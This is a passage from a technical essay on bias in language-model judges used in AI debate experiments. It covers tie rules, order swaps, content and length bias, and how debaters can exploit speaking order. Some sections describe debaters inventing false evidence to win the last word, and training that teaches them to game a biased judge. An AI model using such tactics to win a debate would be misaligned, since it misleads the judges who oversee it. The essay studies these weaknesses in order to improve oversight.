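The tie rule goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, in which Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge preferred the same response in both orders, and otherwise called a tie. The rule makes sense for chatbots, because two responses can be equally good. But in most debate experiments one answer is right and the other is wrong, so a tie is never the right verdict.

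Soumik (2026) tested the rule in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, which compares nine ways of reducing bias in five model judges. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, swapping the responses and calling disagreements ties raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels by 4.7 points, from 63.5% to 68.2%. The other four judges gained between 0.7 and 3.0 points. Flash's gain was statistically significant on its own but not after correcting for the study's 20 statistical comparisons.

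Some of that gain may have come from calling more ties, not from choosing the better response more often. People labelled 24% of these comparisons as ties. Flash labelled 4% as ties when it saw only one order, and 13% under the new rule.

The rule did worse on LLMBar, whose adversarial items pair a clearly better response with one that is only superficially attractive. All five judges became less accurate. The paper's text gives losses of 3 to 13 points, but its results table shows losses of 1.5 points for Flash to 11.1 for GPT-4o. No item had a tie as its correct label, so a judge had to be right in both orders to score. The rule threw away correct verdicts and could add none, except through chance variation between calls. The same would happen in a debate experiment that counted ties as errors.

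Reducing the number of flips may help more than choosing a rule for them. When Claude Sonnet 4 scored both responses against a rubric and reasoned step by step before each verdict, its ties on MT-Bench fell from 33% to 12%, and its agreement with the human labels rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. Some of the ties that disappeared had not been flips, however, because Claude had called 24% of the comparisons ties when it judged them in a single order.

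### Balanced votes that cancel out

More votes don't remove the problem. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (August 2026) analyses a voting scheme that calls the judge four times, using two wordings of the instructions and showing the answers in both orders for each. An answer wins if it gets at least three of the four votes.

Suppose a judge gives four verdicts, two in each order, and the majority decides. If the judge picks the correct answer 60% of the time in either order, the correct answer wins 47.5% of the time, loses 17.9% and ties 34.6%. If the judge always picks the correct answer in one order and picks it 20% of the time in the other, the average is still 60%, but the correct answer wins only 36% of the time and ties the other 64%.

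It also never reaches a wrong one. If a coin toss settles the ties, the order effect raises accuracy from 64.8% to 68%, whereas it lowers accuracy under the other rule.

The rule for handling ties can change a measured result, as tests of Qwen3.6-27B show. The researchers compared the model's four-call votes on 40 questions at temperatures of 1 and 0. Two-two ties rose from 19.1% at the higher temperature to 38.8% at the lower one. Lowering the temperature changed accuracy by an estimated −1.9 points when ties counted as no decision and +8.0 points when a coin flip settled them. The choice of rule alone moved the estimate by 9.84 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 18.0.

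Neither accuracy change was clearly different from zero, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lower temperature helped or hurt. For the other model, Gemma4-31B-IT, ties hardly increased, and the rule moved the estimate by only 0.47 points.

Almost all of Qwen's ties came from its preference for the response shown first. Across five datasets at temperature zero, it produced 929 two-two ties, and in 905 of them all four calls had picked whichever response came first, so asking it again would have produced the same pattern.

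Whether these ties are harmful depends on what happens to undecided cases. On the same 40 questions, lowering Qwen's temperature reduced wrong decisions by 12.8 points and increased undecided cases by 14.7. By these estimates, the trade is worthwhile if an undecided case is less than 0.87 times as bad as a wrong decision, but the statistical evidence is firm only if it is less than about 0.17 times as bad. An experimenter who can easily pass undecided debates to a person has good reason to accept more ties, but one who needs an answer every time doesn't.

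### Does confidence identify the flips?

If a judge always had low confidence in the verdicts that change when the order is reversed, an experimenter could have it read most debates once and request a second reading only when its confidence was low. This seems to work for at least one typed decision model, Jev. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites an earlier test in which reversing the order changed 46% of the verdicts Jev had given with a probability below 0.6, but only three of the 1,293 it had given with a probability of 0.9 or more.

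A confidence threshold worked much less well in debate. Khan and colleagues measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A and B. They expected confidence near 50% whenever swapping the answers changed the verdict. Confidence was lower on average in those debates, but in 25% of cases the model was over 98% confident and still reversed its choice after the swap. It is unclear from the paper whether this is a quarter of all the debates or a quarter of the reversals. Either way, a threshold would have missed many reversals.

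Averaging the two verdicts cancels out confidence that comes only from the order. If the judge gives Rome a 98% chance when Rome comes first and a 2% chance when it comes second, the average is 50%. But the experimenter can detect this flip only by having the judge read the debate in both orders. It makes sense to test a sample of debates this way, to check whether low confidence predicts flips, before using confidence to choose which debates need a second reading.

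### When the two verdicts agree

Agreement between the two orders is a useful sign when choosing a judge. Feng and colleagues found that the more consistent of their 13 models were also more accurate on two other benchmarks, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. Agreement is much weaker evidence that any particular verdict is right.

Perplexity Decider gave the same verdict in both orders on 92% of the pairs in the October 2026 study, but it picked the better response in only 75% of them. The pairs where its verdict flipped can account for at most 8 of the 25 points of error, so it picked the worse response both times on at least 17% of the pairs. Some of these may not be real mistakes, since the labels came from public preference datasets in which the rejected response is sometimes just as good.

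A judge can be wrong in both orders because the debater for the correct answer argued poorly, or because of content bias, which swapping sides does not remove. Suppose Rome's debater forgets to mention the latitudes and the judge finds the argument about lemons convincing, so merit and content bias add up to −3 for Rome. With the same slot bias of 0.9, the judge picks New York 89% of the time when Rome comes first and 98% of the time when Rome comes second. If the readings are independent, the judge picks New York in both orders 87% of the time.

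## Why does a bias toward an answer's content survive the swap?

When two answers swap slots, each keeps its length, its tone and its fit with the judge's beliefs. Because *c* keeps its sign, averaging preserves content bias along with merit.

Suppose the true answer has the better case (*t* = 0.5), but content bias works against it (*c* = −1) and the judge favours the first slot (*b* = 1).

| Situation | Log-odds of the true answer | Chance of picking it |
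|---|---|---|
| True answer first | 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 0.5 | 62.2% |
| True answer second | 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.5 | 18.2% |
| Mean of the two chances | | 40.2% |
| Same judge without slot bias | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 37.8% |
| Same judge without either bias | 0.5 | 62.2% |

With the order balanced, the judge picks the true answer 40.2% of the time, so the weaker case usually wins. When the true answer comes first, the two biases happen to cancel and the judge looks unbiased. An experimenter who began with that order and then balanced it would see accuracy drop from 62.2% to 40.2%, even though the judge was no worse, because balancing would remove the slot bias that had been hiding the content bias.

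Extra readings don't help either, because they would only make the experimenter more certain of the wrong verdict. After 100 readings, half in each order, the 95% interval for how often the judge picks the true answer would run from about 32% to 49%, and the true answer would win a majority of the votes only about 1% of the time. After 1,000 readings, the interval would narrow to about 38% to 43%.

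Content bias can partly even out over a whole set of questions. Suppose padding favours the true answer on half the questions and the false answer on the other half. A judge with a merit term of 0.5, a content bias of 1 toward whichever answer the padding favours, and no slot bias would then score 59.8%. A judge with the same merit term, a slot bias of 1 and no content bias gets the same score when the order is balanced. But experimenters randomize the slots, not the padding. If false answers attract more padding, accuracy stays too low however many questions the experimenter adds. Even if padding favours true and false answers equally often, the judge has a 62% chance of picking the false answer on each question where padding favours it.

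### Why the two verdicts can't reveal it

From the log-odds of 0.5 and −1.5, an experimenter can work out that *b* is 1 and that *t* + *c* is −0.5. At least three different situations fit those numbers:

- a good case before a judge who is biased against it (*t* = 0.5, *c* = −1);
- a poor case before a judge with no content bias (*t* = −0.5, *c* = 0);
- a very poor case before a judge who is biased in its favour (*t* = −1.5, *c* = 1).

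In all three cases, the judge picks the answer 62.2% of the time when it is in the first slot and 18.2% of the time when it is in the second, so collecting more verdicts can't distinguish between them.

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove the general version for models that compare pairs of texts. If you add some amount to the quality of every text that has a given feature, such as elaborate wording, and subtract the same amount from the judge's supposed bias towards that feature, every predicted verdict stays the same. They then varied the assumed bias on 48 sets of real verdicts and measured how well the model fitted. The fit stayed the same to four decimal places, and using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

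Xu and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians have known about this kind of impossibility for decades. They object that people who publish "debiased" scores from model judges present the bias as something they estimated, when it came from an assumption.

Knowing the right answers helps to detect bias, but it is not enough. In the example, an answer key would show that the judge is wrong 60% of the time, but not whether the judge was biased or the true answer's debater argued badly. With many labelled questions, the experimenter could compare accuracy when the true answer has the longer speeches with accuracy when it has the shorter ones. A large gap would mean that the verdict depends on length or on something that goes with it, which might be better arguments. To tell whether length itself matters, the experimenter has to change the length of the speeches without changing the arguments.

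### The same rhetoric on either side

Liu and colleagues did this in their detective-story experiment. They began with one plain debate for each of four stories. Each side laid out facts from the story, accused its suspect, and then rebutted the other side's case. The researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal with padding, jargon, fallacies or anchoring (their name for repeated appeals to the opening facts), and left the opponent's speeches unchanged. They made two versions of each style for each side of each story, which gave 64 manipulated debates, or 68 with the plain ones. Each participant judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for picking the side that accused the real culprit.

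The first speaker won 66.9% of verdicts when it had the added rhetoric and 49.7% when its opponent had it. The study's 8.6-point shift is half of this 17.2-point difference. The stories, suspects and speaking order were the same in both conditions, so they cannot explain the shift. A shift this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002).

No single style had a significant effect. The estimates were 11.1 points for padding, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, each based on about 75 participants, and every interval included zero. The researchers found no evidence that the four differed from one another. The experiment supports the claim that rhetoric of this general kind sways people, but it doesn't show which kind sways them most.

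Six language models had screened the debates beforehand. A manipulated debate passed only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Some of the debates that passed swayed the models strongly. In the plain debate about a stolen leprechaun trophy, five of the six models picked the right side, but none did in a version that added jargon to the wrong side. Ordinary speeches, which are not selected this way, might sway people less.

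The opponent also never saw the rewritten speeches. Its rebuttal answered a fixed summary of the other side's case, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or complain about padding. Debate is supposed to work because an opponent exposes tricks like these, but the experiment measured their effect with nobody exposing them. Finally, the confidence interval comes from resampling the participants, so it doesn't account for variation in the effect between stories, which could be considerable with four stories.

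Noticing the rhetoric helped people resist it but didn't make their verdicts more accurate. Of the 297 participants who read a manipulated debate, 88 correctly identified the manipulated side. They voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but their verdicts were correct 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. The manipulated side was accusing the real culprit in about half the debates, so marking it down for its style hurt accuracy about as often as it helped. Most participants couldn't reliably spot the rhetoric. They reported biased arguing in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the plain ones.

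### When the bias depends on the slot

Some biases belong to neither the slot nor the content alone. A judge might favour the longer answer only when it comes last, perhaps because a long final speech is the freshest in memory. Let *c*₁ be the effect of a feature on answer X when X is first, and *c*₂ its effect when X is second. The log-odds are then *t* + *c*₁ + *b* and *t* + *c*₂ − *b*. Their average is

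*t* + (*c*₁ + *c*₂)/2,

and half their difference is

*b* + (*c*₁ − *c*₂)/2.

So the swap cancels the part of the feature's effect that varies with the slot, as it does any slot bias, but leaves the average effect across slots, which acts as a content bias.

Suppose the true answer's merit gives it log-odds of 0.5, but it is shorter than its rival, and the judge's only bias is to add 1 to the log-odds of a longer answer in the second slot. When the true answer comes first, the rival gets this bonus, and the true answer's log-odds fall to −0.5. When the true answer comes second, the rival gets no bonus, and the true answer's log-odds stay at 0.5. The judge picks the true answer 37.8% of the time in the first order and 62.2% in the second, which averages to exactly 50%.

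From those two figures, an experimenter would probably conclude, wrongly, that the judge favours the second slot and that the debate was close. With speeches of equal length, this judge would show no slot bias and would pick the true answer 62.2% of the time in either order. Checking a judge for slot bias on texts of equal length could therefore miss a bias that appears when the lengths differ.

The detective-story results show weak signs of such a mixture. The first speaker won 70.8% of verdicts in the plain debates, 66.9% when rhetoric was added to the first speaker's side, and 49.7% when it was added to the second speaker's side. Rhetoric therefore changed the first speaker's log-odds of winning by about −0.2 and those of the second speaker, who always had the last word, by about 0.9. The average of these effects, about 0.36, would remain however the speaking order was balanced. But only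 72 people judged the plain debates, and the asymmetry between the speakers is only about twice its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The published analysis assumes that rhetoric helps both speakers equally.

Liu and colleagues attribute a gap in accuracy, 63% against 41%, to speaking order. But each story used only one order, so the stories where the culprit's accuser spoke second may have been harder. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 51% and 29% in those two stories, and 72% and 66% in the two where the accuser spoke first.

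The model judges' verdicts are weak evidence against that explanation. On the plain debates, the six models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the accuser spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second, so the second pair was not harder for them. They chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts, whereas people usually chose the first. The models may have had the opposite slot bias, or they may have found different stories difficult.

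### Longer speeches and prior beliefs

Length has a similar effect on model judges. Khan and colleagues ran a small tournament over 291 questions in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debated, instructed to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and GPT-4-Turbo judged. The debaters' Elo ratings rose clearly with the word count. Opponents in these tournaments swapped answers, and the team normally judged every debate in both orders, so the advantage probably doesn't come from an easier answer or a favoured place in the order.

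Khan and colleagues ran this test because they had been trying out a method in which a second model criticizes an argument and the debater revises it. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, and the researchers could not tell whether they were any better. The tournament doesn't fully settle that question. A 300-word argument has room for more quotations from the story and more replies to the opponent, so it may win partly because it is better. Khan and colleagues say that length and quality are difficult to separate.

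A judge's existing beliefs are another source of content bias, and they differ from one judge to the next. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Both groups judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time.

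| Group | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The paper's headline result is that judges were more accurate with debate than with the single adviser, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, though the second difference is not statistically significant. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate itself. The headline figures differ because the adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical ones somewhat more accurate, not because debate helped mainstream judges three times as much.

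Debate therefore helped people on both sides of the controversy, but their prior beliefs still influenced them. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with strong confidence. Harder claims, rather than stubbornness, might explain some of that decline. Either way, changing which debater speaks first would not help a judge who is already sure that the claim is false, because the claim stays the same.

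### Moving the feature

The most direct remedy is to swap the feature between the sides, as a presentation swap exchanges their slots. The experimenter prepares a plain and an elaborate version of each side's speeches. The judge reads the elaborate version of X against the plain version of its rival, then the plain version of X against the elaborate version of its rival. If elaboration shifts the log-odds by *c*, they are *t* + *c* in the first reading and *t* − *c* in the second, so *c* cancels in the average.

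Balancing both biases takes four readings. With the numbers from the start of this section, they come out as follows:

| Elaborate side | True answer's slot | Log-odds | Chance of picking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | First | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| False answer | Second | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| True answer | First | 2.5 | 92.4% |
| True answer | Second | 0.5 | 62.2% |

The log-odds average 0.5, which is the merit of the true answer. The probabilities average 58.8%, again slightly closer to 50% than the unbiased judge's 62.2%. The true answer is now more likely to win, which slot swaps alone could not have achieved, however many were made.

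Xu and colleagues tested this design on model judges. They assembled answers from true and false statements, so they knew the quality of each answer. Some versions were terse, and others padded the same statements with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no information. When the same content appeared in both versions, the verdicts became informative about the bias. Their measure of how much the fit depended on the assumed bias rose from 0.0000 to 172.7, on a scale where a difference of about 2 is normally enough to rule out a value with 95% confidence.

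All this assumes the two versions are equally good, which is hard to guarantee. When Liu and colleagues padded a side's speeches, they also gave that side an additional supporting reason, so some of padding's 11.1 points may be a fair response to a better case. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the typical accuracy of typed decision models fell from 99% to 42% after an emotional rewrite of the better answer. The rewrite may also have made that answer less clear, so some of that drop may also be fair. Having people check that the two versions make the same argument would reduce these doubts.

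The method also balances only the features that the experimenter thought to move between answers. Removing a bias towards padding doesn't remove a bias towards confidence or a familiar conclusion. And the method can't balance features that no rewrite can move, such as Rome's reputation for warmth when the other answer is New York.

To correct for beliefs, an experimenter can vary the judge instead. If one judge's belief adds 1 to the log-odds of an answer and another's subtracts 1, averaging their log-odds cancels the two. This works only if the judges' beliefs are about equally strong in opposite directions. Recruiting equal numbers of mainstream and sceptical judges, as Rahman and colleagues did, doesn't ensure that, since one group might hold its views much more firmly. On many questions, including the latitude of Rome, nearly everyone starts with the same mistaken belief, so few judges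 lean the other way.

### Equal word limits

A word limit removes the difference in length before the judge reads anything. Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100 words per argument and discarded any argument with fewer than 70 or more than 150. The limit is easy to apply and requires no estimate of the bias. It also works whether the judge favors long arguments or short ones, which matters because the direction of the bias may be unknown. The typed-decision-model study found that the language models from 2026 penalized padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had favored it.

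The limit still allows one speech to be twice as long as the other, and it helps only if the judge is responding to the number of words. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini picked the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time, but marked answers down when the extra words were obvious filler. The model favored the appearance of substance, which a debater can create within 100 words by replacing plain phrases with authoritative ones.

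Equal length limits can also be unfair to one side. If the false answer rests on one vivid quotation and the true answer needs a four-step argument, a tight limit weakens the case for the true answer. A looser limit reduces that risk, but it gives the judge more to read and lets the lengths differ more.

### Subtracting a fitted length effect

The remaining approach leaves the speeches unchanged and corrects the verdicts afterwards. *OSCAR* models the chance that a judge chooses the response in the first slot. It fits a slot term for each judge and can also fit a length term, based on the logarithm of the ratio between the two responses' lengths. Swapping the responses reverses the differences in quality and length together but leaves the slot term unchanged. Swapping can therefore separate the effect of the slot from those of quality and length, but it can't separate the effect of length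 from that of quality.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of quality, *OSCAR* gives each competing model a single score for all its responses. If a model's longer responses win more often than its shorter ones, the fit attributes the difference to length. That is correct only if the longer responses are no better than the shorter ones.

The debate equivalent would be a single skill score for each debater across all questions. If each question has its own term for *t* + *c* and only one transcript, the lengths don't vary within a question, so the effect of length cannot be estimated. Generating several debates on each question would make the lengths vary, but the arguments would vary too.

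On *OSCAR*'s four datasets, adding a slot term reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23%, while adding only a length term reduced it by 0.1% to 1%. Length is still worth accounting for in a debate, because debaters with no word limit could well produce larger differences in length than those datasets contain.

*OSCAR* also gives an example of a content bias that its own data might not reveal. Suppose two model families each supply one competitor and one judge, and both judges pick each competitor half the time. The competitors might be equally good and the judges fair. Or one competitor might be better, with both judges biased against it by exactly enough to hide its lead. In that case, a fair judge of average sensitivity would pick the better competitor 73% of the time. The two judges' verdicts fit both explanations perfectly, whichever order the competitors appear in. Adding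 a judge from a third family can show which explanation is right, provided that judge has no preference between the two families.

### When the feature goes with real quality

A fitting program will usually output a value for content bias even when the data can't determine one, because it starts from an assumption, typically that quality is unrelated to the feature. If the feature is length, any part of the texts' apparent quality that rises with length then counts as bias.

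Suppose long speeches have log-odds 1.0 higher than short ones, with 0.6 coming from the additional evidence they contain and 0.4 from the judge's liking for length. The program would subtract the full 1.0. Long speeches would then score 0.6 below their merit, a larger error than the 0.4 above it they would have scored without the correction.

The results of Xu and colleagues follow this pattern. In their main test, they added elaboration at random, so it was almost unrelated to quality. The task was to find the best five of 30 answers from a judge's comparisons. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, treating elaboration as a bias raised the share of the best five that were found from 50% to 82%. The correction raised this share by 20 to 32 percentage points for five biased but otherwise competent judges, and did nothing for the strongest models, which had little bias to remove. With a simulated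 unbiased judge, it lowered the share from 86% to 79%.

As the correlation between elaboration and quality rose, the correction's benefit shrank, then became a loss at a correlation somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup. The same correction helped on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and hurt on SummEval and Nectar, where the texts were not designed to separate appearance from quality. It could help or hurt in debates. Padding is unlikely to correlate with merit, but in a debate about a long story, the side with more evidence may well write more.

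A correction can first be tested on a small number of items whose quality is already known, and applied only if it brings the judge's ranking closer to the known one. In 6,000 trial decisions with at least ten such items, no correction that passed the test made the results worse, although the true rate of such mistakes is estimated to be possibly as high as 6%. The test has to be repeated for each judge, feature and task, because a correction that helps in one combination can do harm in another. For debates, this requires trusted answers to some questions that resemble those the judge will later decide without such answers.

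## Does balancing the order still work when debaters adapt to it?

The calculations so far assume fixed speeches, but a debater who knows its place in the order can tailor its speech to that place. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) point out that debaters can get away with much bolder claims when they know the opponent won't get to respond.

Suppose the judge in the Rome debate has neither slot bias nor content bias. If both debaters write their final speeches at the same time, Rome's merit gives it log-odds of 0.5, and the judge picks Rome 62% of the time. If they speak in turn and New York's debater speaks last, it invents an atlas that puts Rome on the 38th parallel, and Rome's log-odds fall to −1.5. If Rome's debater speaks last, it doesn't need to invent anything, and its final correction raises the log-odds only to 0.9. The judge therefore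 picks Rome 18% of the time when New York's debater speaks last and 71% when Rome's does, an average of 45%.

Re-running the debate with the order swapped would give each side the last word equally often, but the worse case would still win more often than not, because a debater who is willing to lie gains more from the last word. The debaters write different speeches in each order, so balancing the order averages the results of two different debates. That average may differ from the result of a debate in which neither side gains from the order.

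### A game that is fair to the debaters

Kovařík and Carey model debate as a zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss. Both debaters know the truth. Each chooses an answer without seeing the other's, and then they take turns arguing. If both argue as well as possible, each pair of answers has a definite expected payoff, so the debaters can choose their answers by comparing these payoffs.

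Let *v*(*x*, *y*) be the first debater's expected payoff when it answers *x* and its opponent answers *y*. If a coin toss decides who speaks first, and the rules treat the debaters alike, then

*v*(*y*, *x*) = −*v*(*x*, *y*).

The choice of answers is then a symmetric zero-sum game. The same answers are best for both debaters, and if both play well, each expects a payoff of zero. But the symmetry is between the debaters, not between true and false answers.

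The paper's simplest version is called feature debate. The world is a list of facts, or features, and each argument truthfully reveals one of them. The answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1. The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them properly, but can hear only a limited number of arguments and doesn't account for how the debaters selected them. Each debater's payoff is the distance between the opponent's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between its own answer and that belief.

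For example, a question might depend on four yes-or-no facts arranged in two pairs. The correct answer is 0.4 times the number of pairs whose two facts match, so it is 0, 0.4 or 0.8. The judge thinks each fact is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" and hears one fact from each debater. All four facts are actually "yes", so the correct answer is 0.8.

After the first fact, the judge's belief is 0.4, because each pair still has an even chance of matching. The second speaker can then reveal the other half of the same pair, which proves a match and raises the belief to 0.6, or a fact from the other pair, which proves nothing and leaves the belief at 0.4. The final belief is therefore 0.4 if the debater arguing for a high value speaks first, and 0.6 if that debater speaks second.

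If the debaters answer 0.6 and 0.4, the payoffs are:

| Who speaks second | Judge's final belief | Payoff for answering 0.6 | Payoff for answering 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The debater answering 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| The debater answering 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The second speaker gains 0.2 either way, so with a random order each debater's expected payoff is zero. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers under a random order are exactly those between the two final beliefs, which here are 0.4 and 0.6.

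The winning answer is 0.4 in one order and 0.6 in the other. Any correct answer is at least 0.1 away from one of these, so the worst-case error is at least 0.1, and it equals 0.1 only if the correct answer is 0.5. In this example the correct answer is 0.8, so the errors are 0.4 and 0.2. Averaging the judge's two beliefs gives 0.5, which is still off by 0.3. Honesty doesn't help a debater either, since one who answered 0.8 against an opponent who answered 0.6 would lose 0.2 in both orders.

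This judge's belief depends only on which facts it has heard, so it has no slot bias and a presentation swap would change nothing. Only a re-run swap, which lets the debaters choose their arguments again, would reveal the second speaker's advantage.

The order also affects which answers the debaters propose. If one debater always spoke second, it would do best to pick 0.4 or 0.6 at random, while its opponent would choose answers that average 0.5. The second speaker would gain 0.1 on average. Reweighting the verdicts afterwards can't recover the answers the debaters would have proposed under a random order.

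More time would solve the problem in this example. If each debater could reveal four facts, either one could show the judge everything, and the judge's belief would reach 0.8 no matter who spoke first.

### Reversing the order as a warning sign

Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order of argument as a test. If the payoffs change significantly, the debate is probably far from promoting the truth. In the example, reversing the order changes each debater's payoff by 0.4, from −0.2 to +0.2 or the reverse. An experimenter who keeps only the average sees a payoff of zero and can't tell that the order mattered, so it is worth saving the result from each order separately.

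In the paper's most extreme case, a judge has to decide whether the number of "yes" facts is odd and expects nearly every remaining fact to be "no". Each new "yes" moves the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other, so whoever speaks last wins. With two fixed answers and a balanced order, accuracy would be about 50%, the same as guessing.

The test can detect a problem, but a debate that passes may still leave the judge far from the right probability. Suppose each argument is independent evidence that shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, regardless of what else the judge has heard. Each debater then uses its strongest arguments, and the order makes no difference. For example, suppose the judge starts undecided, the "yes" side has arguments worth 2, 1 and 1, and the "no" side has one worth 1.5. If each side makes one argument, the judge ends at log-odds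 of 0.5, or a 62% probability of "yes". All the evidence together would give 2.5, or 92%, so the judge's probability is 30 percentage points too low in either order.

The test is also harder to interpret with a real judge, because the judge's own slot bias affects the payoffs. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that anchoring and framing could give the first speaker the advantage in some real debates. Researchers can measure slot bias separately by having the debaters write simultaneously and swapping the order in which the judge sees their arguments. If a judge with little slot bias still gives very different results for the two speaking orders in sequential debates, that would suggest the debaters are making use of the order.

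### Does it help to speak first or last?

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues expected that the second debater might benefit in sequential debate, because it can rebut its opponent's final speech and the opponent can't reply. But they found no significant difference in judge accuracy between simultaneous and sequential debates.

But accuracy is a poor measure of this advantage when the correct answer is equally often on each side. Suppose the correct answer's merit gives it an advantage of 0.5, and speaking last gives either side another 0.5. The judge is then right 73% of the time when the correct side speaks last and 50% when it speaks first. The average is 61.6%, compared with 62.2% if speaking last gave no advantage. A 23-point advantage would therefore change accuracy by less than one point, which an experiment of this size would almost certainly fail to detect. Counting how often the second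 speaker wins would be a far more sensitive measure.

In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues had six pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and contested opinions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each pair held 290 sequential debates. The second debater won significantly more than half the debates in every pairing except GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The design makes it hard to attribute this result to speaking order alone. Before choosing its stance, the opening debater read a description of the judge that the researchers had written to clash with the debater's own views. The models often changed their stance to suit this imaginary judge, but the real judge had no such character and had instructions to be objective. The opener may therefore have tended to defend the stance that the real judge found less appealing, leaving the more appealing one to its opponent. Having the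 other model open doesn't correct this, because it may choose the same stance for the same reason.

The stance clearly mattered, since the judge favoured the same one in an average of 86% of the 12 sequential verdicts on each question. Carro and colleagues also found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held, which would have hurt an opener that had abandoned its own view. The second debater's wins could therefore reflect its extra chance to reply, the judge's preference for arguments in a particular place on the page, or an easier stance to defend.

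In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) found an advantage for the first speaker in the other kind of "debate", in which participants discuss a question and vote. Each group had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models spoke in turn for four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round won. The researchers tested ten combinations of models on 798 multiple-choice questions.

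The strong model had more influence when it spoke first. On questions where the strong and weak models had given different answers when working alone, and the group's final answer was one of those two, the strong model's answer won 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Accuracy was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last.

Part of this effect may come from the strong model facing a majority. It faced no opposition when it spoke first, but when it spoke last, two copies of the same weaker model had already spoken and would often have agreed with each other. Telling the strong model to be less agreeable recovered 9.6 points of its lost influence and raised accuracy by 1.6 points, which suggests it had been giving in too easily.

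The difference in format probably explains much of the conflict between these results. In a judged debate, the speakers can't change sides, so an early speech can't win over the opponent. In a group discussion, the listeners are also the voters, and everyone except the first speaker reads someone else's answer before giving their own. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that participants ended with the option they started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. If the groups in *When Order Matters* behaved similarly, the first speaker had most of its influence while the others were forming their initial answers.

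Speaking first helps a participant whose words shape what the others write, but a finished text can have more influence when it appears later. Xu, Hooi and Qiao cite an experiment by Qian Zhang and colleagues in which agents wrote their views independently and the researchers then varied where each view appeared. Views that appeared later had more influence.

The evidence from people doesn't settle the question, because Liu and colleagues never varied the speaking order within a story.

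Carro's result is the most direct sign of a second-speaker advantage in judged debates, but it may have another cause. A cleaner experiment would assign debaters their answers, run every question in both speaking orders, and count wins by speaking position. Simultaneous debates on the same questions, presented to the judge in both orders, would show how much of the effect came from the judge alone.

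### Order in training rewards

Training can lead debaters to adapt because it reinforces whatever wins. The simplest training methods change the model in proportion to its reward. With these methods, a reward from one random order gives the same expected update as a reward averaged over both orders, but with more noise.

Subtracting the average reward for each slot removes much of that noise without a second reading. If debaters average 0.75 in the first slot and 0.35 in the second, Rome's debater, which earns 0.80 and 0.40, gets 0.05 in either slot after the subtraction. But a debater that can tell which slot it is in can still learn to argue differently in each. An unbiased reward doesn't prevent this, because the debater earns more by doing well in both slots.

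Averaging rewards over the two orders is not enough when training uses a threshold. Suppose a debater scores 1 if the judge's probability for its answer is above one half, and 0 otherwise, and the slot bias is 0.9. An answer whose merit and content bias add up to between −0.9 and 0.9 wins in the first slot and loses in the second. With a random order, every such answer earns one half on average, so a debater gains nothing by raising that sum from −0.2 to 0.5. If the experimenter averages the two probabilities before applying the threshold, the same improvement raises the reward from 0 to 1. The six-out-of-eight rule of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues is also a threshold, although their solver and critic have different jobs and can't simply exchange slots.

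Choosing the best of several drafts creates a similar problem. Suppose a debater writes eight equally good speeches for Rome, and the judge reads each one in a separately randomized order. The chance that at least one gets the favoured slot is 255 in 256, so the best score will almost always be 0.80, although each speech averages 0.60 over the two orders. If the drafts differ in quality, the highest-scoring one will usually be the best of those that happened to get the favoured slot.

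In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by having it debate copies of itself about short stories. In each of two rounds, both debaters wrote a speech at the same time, and the judge saw the two sides in random order. The researchers used a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts as the judge.

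The debaters were trained with a variant of Direct Preference Optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two replies to the same prompt. In each debate, one debater wrote two alternative speeches on each of its turns. Over two rounds, this produced four complete transcripts and three pairs of speeches to compare. Each second-round speech was scored by the judge's confidence for the one transcript that contained it, and each first-round speech by the average for the two transcripts that contained it.

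If the two speeches in a pair scored *C*₀ and *C*₁, training aimed for the model to prefer the first with probability

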